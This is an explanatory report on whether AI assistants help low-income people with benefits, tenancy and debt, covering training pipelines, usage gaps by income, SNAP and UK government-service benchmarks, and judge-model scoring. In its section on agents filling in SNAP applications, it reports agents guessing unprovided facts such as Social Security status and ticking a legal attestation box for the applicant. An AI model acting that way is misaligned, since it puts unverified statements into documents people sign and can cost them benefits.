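# Do AI assistants help with benefits, tenancy and debt as well as with their developers' own problems?

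## What is being compared, and how assistants are made

AI assistants are large language models trained to answer requests in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known, and their makers offer them as help with almost any written request. The people who build and test them are mostly well paid and highly educated, and many write software for a living. Many users live quite differently and may need help with a benefit claim, a landlord or a debt collector. Whether assistants serve those users and handle those problems as well is an empirical matter, involving several separate questions that are easy to confuse.

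Suppose a programmer has changed some code and one of its automatic tests now fails. A tenant has an eviction notice with a date on it. Both paste what they have into the same assistant and ask what to do. The programmer can run the suggested repair and see within seconds whether the test passes, so a bad suggestion wastes a minute. The tenant can't test the advice this way. The right answer depends on where the home is, what kind of tenancy it is, how the landlord served the notice and how many days have passed, and the tenant may learn that the advice was wrong only at a hearing, or after missing one.

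A developer-typical task is one that is common in the work of people who build assistants, such as repairing software. Reading an eviction notice is not developer-typical. Some developers rent too, so the kind of problem should be considered separately from the person who has it.

### From text to assistant

To train an assistant, developers first collect a vast amount of text, much of it from public websites, and repeatedly adjust a neural network so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting network can continue a document convincingly but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it in further stages.

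Most companies keep the details of how they train assistants private, but the makers of Olmo 3, an open model, published theirs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model that learns first to predict text, then from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which a score for each attempt steers the model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the amount of data used for a small version of the model that reasons at length before it answers. The first stage used about 6 trillion tokens of general text. The later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant, used far less: some 2.3 million worked examples, 200,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 105,000 prompts (messages sent to the model by a user or trainer) with automatic checks.

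The model learns from the example answers much as it did from the original text. It practises predicting the response that follows a request, which teaches it to follow instructions (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). People can write these examples, but two other language models produced the ones for Olmo 3.

To collect preferences, developers typically have an annotator, a person paid to write or rate answers used in training, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They can then train a reward model on those choices to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as the score. A newer method skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected answers. A judge model, a language model used to grade another model's answers, can also make the choices, as it did for some of the pairs used to train Olmo 3's ordinary chat version.

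Automatic checks judge a model's work by a test instead of a person's opinion. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, describe a standard exercise in which the model receives a software project with a failing test suite and edits the code, and a program then runs the tests. Training strengthens the behaviour that led to passing attempts. Red-teamers try to make a model behave badly so that faults can be found before release. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

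At each of these steps, somebody decides which problems to include. Developers filter the text, and someone picks which requests get example answers and which ones annotators see. A red-teamer who has never claimed a benefit may not think to probe for a wrong answer that makes a family lose its benefits claim. The choice is clearest in the automatic checks, where the programmer's problem from the opening example is almost word for word the training exercise, while advice on an eviction notice has no test suite to check it.

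Answers to tenants' questions could be checked in a similar way, though. Barber and Denain also describe graders in which a language model scores an attempt against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain or avoid. Housing lawyers could write these rubrics, but that takes money and expert time (their interviewees mostly put the price of a single training task at between $200 and $2,000), and the law differs from place to place. One founder of a company that sells these exercises told them that labs look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Mathematics and code came first for that reason, and office work such as expense reports and customer databases is now growing fast. Solving a tenant's problem is valuable to the tenant, but no company pays a per-user fee for it.

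Published tests have the same emphasis. After a summary, the capabilities chapter of Anthropic's system card begins with six sections on software tests. Later sections cover mathematics, science, finance, legal work and health care, but no heading names benefits, tenancy or personal debt. This is evidence of what a company thinks is worth measuring, but a model can be good at something nobody tested. Models trained heavily on code may well have picked up skills, such as reading conditions carefully, that also help with benefits rules.

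### Three differences and three measures

An assistant could help a tenant less well than a programmer for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

A difference by task means that an assistant does worse on one kind of problem than on another, whoever asks. If it answers questions about eviction notices worse than questions about failing software tests, a programmer facing eviction gets the worse answer too. A difference by user means that an assistant answers the same question worse for one kind of person than for another. Researchers test for this by keeping the question fixed and changing only an identity cue, which is anything in the conversation that suggests who the user is, such as a name, a dialect or a stated job. A difference in use means that people get unequal results from equally good answers because of how they ask, check or act. Even if the assistant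 treats everyone alike, a tenant can lose out by omitting the date of the notice, or by reading sound advice but not knowing where to send the form.

An answer can be worse because it is less helpful, less accurate or less suitably cautious. A helpful answer gives steps that this person can take towards a solution. An accurate answer is true for the place and date in question. Suitable caution is harder to define. An assistant should warn of a deadline, ask for a missing fact, send the user to an adviser or abstain (decline to answer, or admit to not knowing) when, and only when, the stakes and the uncertainty call for it. Too much caution is also a failure. For example, "consult a lawyer" is poor advice for someone who cannot afford one and has a hearing within days.

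The three measures can give different results. The table gives invented scores for an imaginary assistant. Each score is the number of answers out of 100 that experts judged good enough.

| Question and asker | Helpful | Accurate | Suitably cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing test, from a programmer | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Eviction notice, from a programmer | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| The same eviction notice, from a user who mentions a cleaning job | 65 | 70 | 60 |

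When the programmer asks about an eviction notice instead of a failing test, the assistant's helpfulness score stays the same, but its accuracy and caution scores fall. The answers are still clear and practical, but more of them are wrong and fewer include a needed warning. This difference by task is dangerous because users can't tell from how the answers read. When the cleaner sends the same notice, accuracy stays the same as for the programmer, but the answers are vaguer. Because a vague answer can be true, a study that scored only accuracy would report that this assistant treats its users equally. None of these scores measures whether anyone kept their home.

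### Who uses assistants, and for what

Use of assistants rises with income and schooling. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 41% of lower-income, 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots. One in five lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults.

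AI use differs at least as sharply by education. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) released data in April, collected in June 2025, on whether anyone in a household had recently used AI. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) breaks down the results. The share rose from 40.2% in households with under $25,000 a year to 76.7% in those with $150,000 or more, and from 29.6% of people who had not finished high school to 74.9% of those with a bachelor's degree. The gap persists at work. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), which draws on a March 2026 survey, 46% of workers with a degree had used AI on the job to interpret, translate or summarize information, compared with 16% of those with a high school diploma or less.

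Which assistant people use also varies with income. Epoch AI, a research group, pooled three surveys from March and April 2026. Half of US adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, but they made up 79.8% of Claude's weekly users, 60.3% of ChatGPT's and 36.5% of Meta AI's. The Claude estimate is based on only 201 people, but the gap between Claude and Meta AI is far too large to be explained by sampling error. A good result for Claude on tenancy questions would therefore apply to a product that few poor tenants use.

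These gaps feed back into training. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention to Non-Adopters* that developers decide what to improve by studying conversation logs and preferences, both of which come from people who already use assistants. The 23 people they interviewed, who rarely or never used assistants, struggled particularly with insurance, immigration and personal finance. Interviews on that scale cannot show how common such needs are, but they do show how a need can go unrecorded when the people who have it never ask an assistant about it.

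The most direct evidence of what people of different classes type into chatbots comes from *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025). The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, nearly all in the UK and US, and collected 6,482 prompts that respondents said they had sent. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower (rungs 1 to 3), middle (4 to 7) and upper (8 to 10) classes.

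The lower group used chatbots less often. It leaned towards general-knowledge questions, brainstorming and plain conversation, while the middle and upper groups did more writing, coding, mathematics and data analysis. A typical lower-group prompt about money was "What is the best way to reduce my debt", while someone in the upper group asked "how long should I invest for?" Bassignana and colleagues note that summarizing and mathematics suit tests with a known right answer, whereas the tasks more common in the lower group depend on human judgement of quality. Automatic checks used in training will therefore tend to cover the upper group's tasks first.

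The groups also worded their prompts differently. Prompts averaged 27.0 words in the lower group, 22.3 in the middle and 18.4 in the upper. The researchers suspect that a wider vocabulary lets upper-class users be brief, but their own measures found no significant difference in vocabulary diversity between the groups. The mix of tasks could explain some of the gap instead, since describing a personal predicament takes more words than asking about a market trend. The lower group's language was also more concrete, at 2.66 on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), against 2.57 in the upper group, a statistically significant but very small difference. A simple program that guessed a writer's class from word counts scored 39 out of 100, against 25 for always guessing the most common class, so word counts predict class only weakly. The often-repeated finding that poorer users say "hello" and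 "thank you" more often was not statistically significant.

The sample limits how far these findings generalize, because respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies and whose users are unusually familiar with AI. When Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, recruited 2,002 British adults there, 92.7% had used a language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey that they cite. (They too found that more education went with practical use of assistants, but not with social use.) Such samples include almost no one who has never used a chatbot and dreads online forms. Bassignana and colleagues expect the class gaps to be wider in the general population, which is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it. Their measure of class is also imprecise, because respondents placed themselves on the ladder, and people judge their rung by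 comparison with those around them. Some respondents may also have had a chatbot make up their "past" prompts.

The survey's most important limit is that it collected questions but no answers, so it cannot show that anyone got worse help. It does show that people of different classes bring different problems and phrase them a little differently, which might lead to a difference in use. A follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined what models write and found that four of them imitated upper-class style better than lower-class style, but imitating how people write is very different from advising them.

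### People unlike the developers

The phrase "people unlike the developers" covers, first of all, people with low incomes and people with little formal schooling, two groups that overlap but are not the same. A student, for example, may have a low income but be fluent with new tools. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of browsing on home computers, found that ChatGPT use broadly rose with income except in the lowest brackets, probably because students and recent graduates fall into them. Zhou and colleagues found large gaps in use by education and smaller ones by income. The Phoenix Center's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* found, in a regression on 7,209 adults from the Census survey, that use rises strongly with both education and income. A well-paid skilled tradesman who left school at sixteen and a graduate on unemployment benefit would need different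 things from an assistant, even if they got the same letter from their landlord.

Migration and disability each create different barriers. A migrant may hold a doctorate and still have to deal, in a second language, with rules that depend on immigration status. Plainer wording would do little for that person, and Anthropic's system card states that Claude's "output quality varies by language". A disabled claimant may understand the rules perfectly but be unable to type for long or read a dense screen of text. Voice input might help that claimant a great deal, but it would not correct a wrong statement about housing law.

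Patterns from Britain and America may not hold elsewhere either. In those two countries, the lower group in the Bassignana survey used chatbots more for entertainment and less for work and study. But *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found the opposite pattern across countries. Schooling took a larger share of use in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.64 with national income), while leisure took a larger share in richer ones (0.69). A result for low-income Americans is therefore evidence only about them, and a test that pools them with migrants, disabled people and everyone outside rich countries could produce an average that hides the failure it was meant to find.

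## Food assistance in the United States

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once called food stamps, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Recipients spend the money with a payment card known as an EBT card. In 2025 SNAP served an average of 42.1 million people a month, at about $188 each, according to Schanzenbach (2026), in *Why Is SNAP Enrollment Falling So Fast?*

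Questions about SNAP are hard to answer because the rules come from several levels of government. Federal law sets the basic rules, and states choose among the options it leaves open. For example, an unemployed person with $10,000 in the bank can probably get SNAP in California but not in Texas. States also run the programme, though in ten of them counties or similar districts do much of the administration. Some of what clients need to know isn't in any statute, such as how their local office reschedules a missed interview.

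The rules also changed in July 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act became law. Before then, adults aged 18 to 54 without dependents could get SNAP for only three months in three years unless they worked or trained for at least 80 hours a month. The act extended that limit to people aged 55 to 64, parents whose youngest child is 14 or older, veterans, homeless people and young adults who have left foster care. It also gives states a reason to be strict. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits.

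A year after the act passed, 5.5 million fewer people were receiving SNAP, a fall of 13%. Schanzenbach attributes part of the fall to the new eligibility rules, but much of it to how states have responded to new paperwork and penalties. Procedure was already a serious obstacle. One in three applicants is turned down for not completing the process rather than for being ineligible, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. Huff (2026) reports in *Texas SNAP participation drops to a 17-year low as the feds tighten* that Texas now handles 64% of applications within the 30-day limit, against a required 95%. Arizona has lost about half of its recipients, and Sanchez (2026), in *SNAP cuts in Arizona tied to missed DES phone interviews*, links lost benefits there to dropped calls and missed interviews.

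### What the Public Benefits Bench measures

People who can't get through to a benefits office may well ask a chatbot instead. *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests the answers they would get. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published the benchmark in June with support from the Center for Civic Futures, which funds experiments with technology in public services. Vals AI updated the ranking in October.

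The benchmark has 459 scenarios covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. SNAP experts validated a rubric for each scenario. The rubrics contain 2,931 points, or between six and seven per scenario. The published scores are based on a random sample of 230 scenarios.

Each scenario combines an opening question with background that the client can supply later. For example, a client might ask whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana and give the size of the bonus only when it comes up. GPT-5.5 plays the client, the assistant under test answers, and Claude Opus 4.7, the judge model, marks each rubric point as met or missed. The pass rate is the share of points met.

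Vals AI tested twelve assistants with and without web search. When they gave a single answer, they averaged 28.2% without search and 32.7% with it. In conversation, they averaged 52.7% without search and 58.4% with it.

Conversation helps so much because the first question usually leaves out facts that the answer depends on. An assistant that can reply only once about the Indiana bonus must either cover every kind of bonus or guess which kind the client means. If it can ask which kind, it can apply the rule to that client. Vals AI compares this with the eligibility interview, which people who run SNAP regard as the best protection against errors.

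Web search can help when an assistant doesn't know a state's policy or learned it before the law changed, but the answer then depends on the accuracy of the pages it finds. *SNAP Outreach for Veterans*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found outdated information on the federal government's own SNAP eligibility site about whether the three-month limit applies to veterans. An assistant that relied on that site could mislead a veteran. Two of the twelve assistants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly worse with search than without it.

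### Unused benefits in Missouri

In one published conversation that illustrates the scoring, the simulated client asks how long leftover SNAP money stays on an EBT card in Missouri after eligibility ends.

Federal rules require states to remove unused benefits after 274 days, or about nine months, but let each state choose when the count starts. A state can count from the last time the household used its card, so even a small purchase restarts the count for the whole balance. Or it can count from the day each month's money arrives, in which case using the card doesn't protect older deposits. Under that second option, any unspent part of a deposit made on May 10, 2026 would be removed on about February 8, 2027, even if the household had used the card every week.

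According to Vals AI's notes for the scenario, Missouri uses the second option. The notes also call for an answer that gives the exact period, describes the notice a household gets before it loses money, explains whether the state first takes unused benefits offline, and warns that a large balance is a target for thieves.

The assistant found the 274-day limit, both options and the 30-day notice. It also found a November 2025 memo in which the US Department of Agriculture urged states to adopt the second option. But it could not find out which option Missouri used, because the state's public web pages don't give the rule and its internal policy memos are behind a password. The assistant admitted this, advised the client to plan for the stricter rule and spend everything by late January 2027, and wrote a question for the client to ask the state agency.

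The judge passed three of the five rubric points, for a score of 60%. The two failed points were probably Missouri's actual choice and the theft warning, since the assistant mentioned stolen benefits but never advised against letting a balance build up.

A client who followed this advice would have lost no money. The answer is close to ideal on caution, because the assistant declined to state the one fact it couldn't confirm and still gave a plan that was safe either way. Its practical weakness, which the score doesn't capture, is that the two replies run to more than 2,000 words, with tables and legal citations, for someone who asked a one-sentence question. Propel, a company that builds products for SNAP recipients, describes a test for sixth-grade readability in its article series *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, and this answer would probably fail it.

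The Missouri conversation also complicates the finding about follow-up questions. The assistant asked none before answering. The client, played by GPT-5.5, did ask questions, several of them directly about what the notes covered: which option Missouri uses, whether a small purchase protects older money, and how the notice will arrive. GPT-5.5 could ask these because Vals AI had given it the notes as background. A real client who had never heard of the two options would be unlikely to raise them. Vals AI reports that GPT-5.5 followed its instructions with 99.89% fidelity, but that figure does not measure how closely it resembles a real client, who may be tired and typing on a phone.

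So at least some of the gain from conversation comes from a well-briefed client who steers the assistant towards points on the rubric, and from the extra chances a longer exchange gives it to meet them. The gain also depends heavily on the version of the benchmark. In the first version, which Vals AI has since archived, the averages were 42.9% for a single answer, 49.5% with search, 50.0% with conversation and 56.3% with both. Conversation added 7.6 percentage points (the averages included a thirteenth model) and search added 6.9. In the revised version, conversation added 24.5 points and search added 4.5.

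Vals AI must have changed how it ran or graded the test, because the models did not get worse at answering in a single reply. In both versions, assistants do best with conversation and search together, and their average score with both barely changed. Only the revised version supports the claim that conversation matters five times as much as search.

### Which topics are hardest

Topic averages in the revised version range from 41.2% for the three questions about denials to 86.1% for the two about certification periods (how long an approval lasts). The certification average was 66.7% in the archived version, so changing the test's set-up raised it by almost 20 points.

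Assistants scored 41.5% on the six questions about fraud. Vals AI describes "overpayments and fraud" as the hardest stage of a SNAP case, but that stage has the same score and number of questions as fraud alone. Assistants averaged 74.2% on the four questions about overpayment, so the stage's low score does not show that they are worst at helping clients with letters demanding repayment.

Weak results on common topics are better evidence. Assistants averaged 54.8% on the 43 questions about income, 55.1% on the 22 about who counts as part of a household, and 56.0% on the 70 that arise when a client's circumstances change. They did about as well in states where counties run SNAP as in other states, which is surprising given how much local procedure varies. Vals AI suggests this may be because the training data covers large county-run states such as California and New York better.

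The experts who worked on the benchmark saw assistants struggle with local office procedures, some recent changes in law, and questions that combine several rules. Assistants averaged 51.7% on immigrants' eligibility, which changed in 2025, though there were only six questions on it. They did better on the work requirements, which changed at the same time, averaging 59.6%, perhaps because people had written far more about those online.

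Another benchmark, PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), suggests that the rules themselves are not the main obstacle. It gives models the facts about 100 households and scores the US tax and benefit amounts they calculate against PolicyEngine's own figures. In September the best model, GPT-6 Sol, got 95.0% exactly right, for under three cents per household. On the Public Benefits Bench the same model scored 56.6% and ranked 40th of 50. The two benchmarks cover different material, and PolicyBench's score is not for SNAP alone. Still, a model that calculates entitlements with few errors when given the facts may do poorly when it has to get them from a client, find out what a local office does and explain the next step.

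### Better models, and who can afford them

The table shows part of the October ranking, in which every assistant had both conversation and search. The times cover the assistant's own work across the whole conversation.

| Assistant (rank of 50) | Pass rate | Cost per question | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (1) | 76.9% | $3.95 | 30 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2) | 74.9% | $7.48 | 48 min |
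| Wonder Full (3) | 73.8% | $4.64 | 73 min |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (8) | 68.9% | $0.08 | 37 min |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (11) | 68.5% | $0.59 | 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (13) | 68.1% | $1.89 | 13 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (18) | 66.5% | $8.85 | 61 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (22) | 65.3% | $1.01 | 3 min |
| GPT-6 Sol (40) | 56.6% | $2.49 | 31 min |

The test has only 230 questions, so a gap of a point or two between neighbouring models probably means little. Claude Opus 5 still led in November on Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* page. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models in the original June study, scores 70.4% in the revised version, so the top score has risen by more than six points. That counts against Vals AI's argument that the bottleneck is missing data and not the models. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessors without states opening their manuals, although no improvement will let a model read Missouri's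 password-protected memos. Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 was six points below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol was ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

The improvement is clear over a longer period. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* describes a test of 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released over about 18 months. In August and September 2025, the company asked each model whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can get SNAP. Federal policy sets an asset limit of $3,000, or $4,500 for a household with an elderly or disabled member. An assistant that repeated those limits would mislead most people, because 37 states and Washington, DC have dropped them for most applicants.

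GPT-3.5, one of the oldest models in the test, answered that the savings "may make you ineligible". Models from mid-2024 mentioned only vaguely that some states had no savings limit. The best newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, suggested that the applicant would probably qualify, depending on the state, and named the 13 states that still had a limit. Some added that Nebraska's limit is $25,000, so the applicant could qualify even there.

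This result comes from one question, and Propel used Claude Opus 4.1, one of the top-ranked models, to do the analysis. It shows the direction of change but can't be used to estimate a rate. In an earlier Propel test of 25 questions, models scored between 48% and 80%. In one question, a SNAP recipient in California who has just started a job asks when to report the income. Only one of the models Propel tried correctly answered that, in this case, the recipient could wait until the next scheduled report.

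The better answers may not reach the people who need them. Vals AI warned in June that many of the best models were behind premium prices or paid subscriptions. One question to Claude Opus 5 costs about four dollars, or about 2% of an average recipient's monthly benefit. People who use a chat app don't pay by the question, but a company has little reason to spend that much on a question from someone who pays nothing. It can use a smaller model or allow less searching. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Vals AI ran without extended reasoning, scored 54.3% at 22 cents a question.

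By October, good answers had become much cheaper. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which had led the twelve-model comparison, for less than a twentieth of the price. The smaller MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 67.6% for three cents. At those prices, a charity or state agency could pay for the answers itself.

The remaining problem is distribution, since a cheap model helps only if it is in a product that SNAP clients open. Among the three assistants whose users Epoch AI compared, Claude had the richest users and Meta AI the poorest. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 is about eight points behind Claude Opus 5. That gap is much smaller than the one between a single answer and a conversation with search, so how an app is set up may matter more to a poor user than which company made it. Vals AI did not test the free versions of these apps.

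Waiting half an hour for a chatbot is tedious, and few people would expect to. But Vals AI reports that waits on many state phone lines routinely exceed an hour.

### Does the judge mark too harshly?

To choose a judge model, Vals AI compared the marks of four candidates with those of SNAP experts on 20 answers, which contained 124 rubric points. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 80.6% of the points, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 79.8%. The published counts for Claude Opus 4.7 add up to 122, two short of the stated total:

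| | Experts passed the point | Experts failed the point |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 67 | 7 |
| Judge failed it | 15 | 33 |

The experts passed 82 of these 122 points (67.2%) and the judge passed 74 (60.7%), so the judge's overall mark on this sample was six to seven percentage points too low. But the sample is small, and a judge equally likely to err in either direction would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 about 13% of the time.

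The effect could be larger for the best assistants. The judge failed 15 (18%) of the 82 points that the experts passed. At that rate, a flawless assistant would score only about 82%, and Claude Opus 5, at 76.9%, would be close to the maximum.

The counts also allow a rough correction. If experts would pass a share *p* of an assistant's points, the expected score is 0.817*p* + 0.175(1 − *p*), because the judge passes 81.7% of the points that deserve to pass and 17.5% of those that don't. Setting that equal to Claude Opus 5's reported score of 0.769 gives a *p* of about 0.93. This isn't a reliable estimate of the model's real score, because the error rates come from 20 answers by a single model, GPT-5.5, and the judge may treat other models' answers differently. But the calculation shows that the true figure could be far from the reported 77%. It is also hard to tell whether 80.6% agreement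 is poor without knowing how often two experts would agree.

The judge and four of the top five assistants are Claude models. A judge might favour writing that resembles its own, and the calibration could not have revealed this because it used only GPT-5.5's answers. Code for America, a non-profit partner in the benchmark, announced in May that it was building Claude-based tools for SNAP caseworkers with Anthropic (Code for America, 2026). None of this shows that the ranking is wrong, but using a second judge from another company would be an easy way to check it.

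### Should people trust the answers?

Vals AI concludes that "nothing suggests AI is to be trusted with benefits guidance" and advises states to steer residents towards other sources. The scores alone don't justify such a strong conclusion.

The benchmark's pass rate gives equal weight to omissions, false statements and missing warnings, so it does not measure how often answers are incorrect. The archived version nevertheless treats a pass rate of 71.7% as meaning that people get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. The Missouri reply missed two points in five but gave safe advice, while an answer that met nine points in ten could get the filing deadline wrong, which would be far worse for the client. Vals AI acknowledges part of this problem and wants to sort future questions by how much is at stake.

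The study's more serious gap is its lack of a human baseline. Vals AI did not report giving the 230 questions to caseworkers or hotline staff and grading their answers against the same rubrics. The nearest official figure is the payment error rate that Blake reports, 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, which covers both overpayments and underpayments. It does not measure the quality of advice, since a correct payment can follow bad advice, but it does show that trained staff make mistakes even with the case file in front of them.

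People who don't use an AI assistant can't always reach a caseworker. Someone in Arizona whose calls keep dropping may have to guess or rely on a relative's memory of the old rules. Steering that person away from an assistant helps only if they can get through to a caseworker.

Propel's savings question does, however, illustrate a good argument for Vals AI's side. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a laid-off worker that $10,000 in the bank rules out SNAP. The worker never applies, so there is no denial to appeal and no record of the mistake. When a caseworker makes a wrong decision, the applicant at least gets a letter and a right to a hearing. The benchmark does not measure how often assistants wrongly discourage eligible people, which would be more useful than the overall pass rate.

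On the present evidence, it is reasonable to use a good assistant to understand a notice, prepare for an interview or work out what to ask the agency, but not to give up a claim or risk missing a deadline because of its answer. Caseworkers may be better able than claimants to catch an assistant's mistakes. *SNAP scenarios*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, supplies the test questions for an experiment on how a chatbot's accuracy affects the accuracy of caseworkers.

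### Letting an assistant fill in the form

Some assistants can now operate a web browser and complete an application. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes a trial of ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork on California's and Florida's online applications. The applicant was an invented woman who lived alone, had no income, paid $1,000 a month in rent and had $5,000 in the bank. Propel told the agents to fill in the form without submitting it.

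ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork both found the right website and programme, and both went beyond the minimum application, which needs only a name, an address and a signature. ChatGPT Agent uploaded a bank statement. Claude Cowork couldn't upload the statement, but noticed that its balance differed from the one in the application. Neither completed the full form within an hour without help.

The agents' worst faults came from a lack of caution. When Propel had left out a fact, they usually guessed, even on questions that affect eligibility or the amount of benefit. When asked for a Social Security number, ChatGPT Agent wrote that the applicant didn't have one and Claude Cowork wrote that she had applied for one, though Propel had told them neither. Both agents also ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read a legal statement.

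An applicant who gets bad advice can check it before acting on it. But when an agent fills in the application, its guess becomes part of a document she signs, and she may not reread forty screens of answers to find it.

Propel's trial covered one simple household, and Propel calls it exploratory and not a reproducible evaluation. Even so, one of the smallest errors could have led a real applicant to lose her benefits. The phone number in Propel's instructions had an extra digit, and both agents entered the first ten digits. Claude Cowork noticed the problem but didn't ask which digit was wrong, while ChatGPT Agent didn't notice it. In a state that interviews applicants by phone, the agency would then have called the wrong number.

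## Questions about British government services

Some of the information an American claimant needs is available only with a password from a state agency. Britain should be an easier case for AI assistants. Since 2012 the UK government has published its guidance in plain English on a single public website, GOV.UK, and AI developers have probably included much of it in their training data. If assistants still give wrong answers about benefits or birth certificates, a lack of public documents is unlikely to be the reason.

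In February 2026, the Open Data Institute, a London non-profit, and its partners released CitizenQuery-UK, a test of 22,066 questions about British government services, each with a reference answer. To make the questions, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*) downloaded 2,781 GOV.UK pages and gave them to Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba. They told the model to invent a UK resident, write a question that this person might ask, and answer it from the page alone. They modelled the questions on posts in public forums, mainly Reddit, to make them sound natural.

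The questions come from invented people, each with an age group, a nation, an occupation, a level of digital skill, one of five levels of education and one of three levels of household income, the lowest of which is "under poverty limit". The questions cover all 16 topics on the GOV.UK home page, from benefits and housing to driving and business tax. Most are about how to do something.

The researchers put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four ChatGPT models. All eleven answered from memory, without searching the web, so the results are weak evidence of how well a chat app that looks up GOV.UK before replying would do.

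### How the scoring works

A small classifier first removes abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, then splits each remaining answer into separate claims. For example, "Apply online within three months" contains one claim about where to apply and another about the deadline. The researchers had already split the reference answers into facts in the same way. The same Llama model compares each claim with these facts and marks it as supported only if they back it up.

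Two numbers come out of this. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, the number of facts in the reference, with a maximum of 1. The final score, F1@K, is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer about a benefit has 5 facts, and an assistant's answer makes 12 claims, of which the reference supports 4. Precision is 4/12, or 0.33, and recall is 4/5, or 0.8, so F1@K is 0.47. If the assistant had made the same 4 supported claims and only one unsupported claim, its F1@K would have been 0.8.

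The eight unsupported claims in the longer answer might all be true. The formula treats a true statement that the reference omits the same way as a false one. This is partly deliberate, since Majithia and colleagues want answers about as long as GOV.UK's own, but it means the score measures resemblance to a short reference answer as well as accuracy.

### High scores and occasional complete misses

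The table gives results for eight of the eleven models when they saw no sample answers. "Extra claims" is how many more claims an answer contains, on average, than the reference has facts.

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Standard deviation | Abstained | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
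| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Every model's median is well above its mean, which happens when most answers score high and a minority score very low. ChatGPT 5.2 is an extreme case. If one in seven of its answers scored zero and the rest scored 0.95, its mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly as published. A correct answer would also score zero if the reference was faulty, but some of the low scores surely reflect real mistakes, and a user has no obvious way to tell which answers are wrong.

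The Open Data Institute published several of the mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, gave a wrong answer about Guardian's Allowance, which is a payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. According to the answer, a carer could claim only as the guardian of a child who had died, and not while receiving other benefits for the child. The government pays the allowance on top of Child Benefit. A grandparent who believed the answer would give up the claim, and as with Propel's question about savings and SNAP, no official would know. Llama 3.1 8B's answer wrongly required a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate, which could lead a parent to spend money needlessly. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, which doesn't offer it.

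Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* said the findings showed that popular models cannot give reliable information about key services. That is too strong, since the typical answer in the test scored above 0.9, although "reliable" is fair if it means that someone can act on an answer without checking it.

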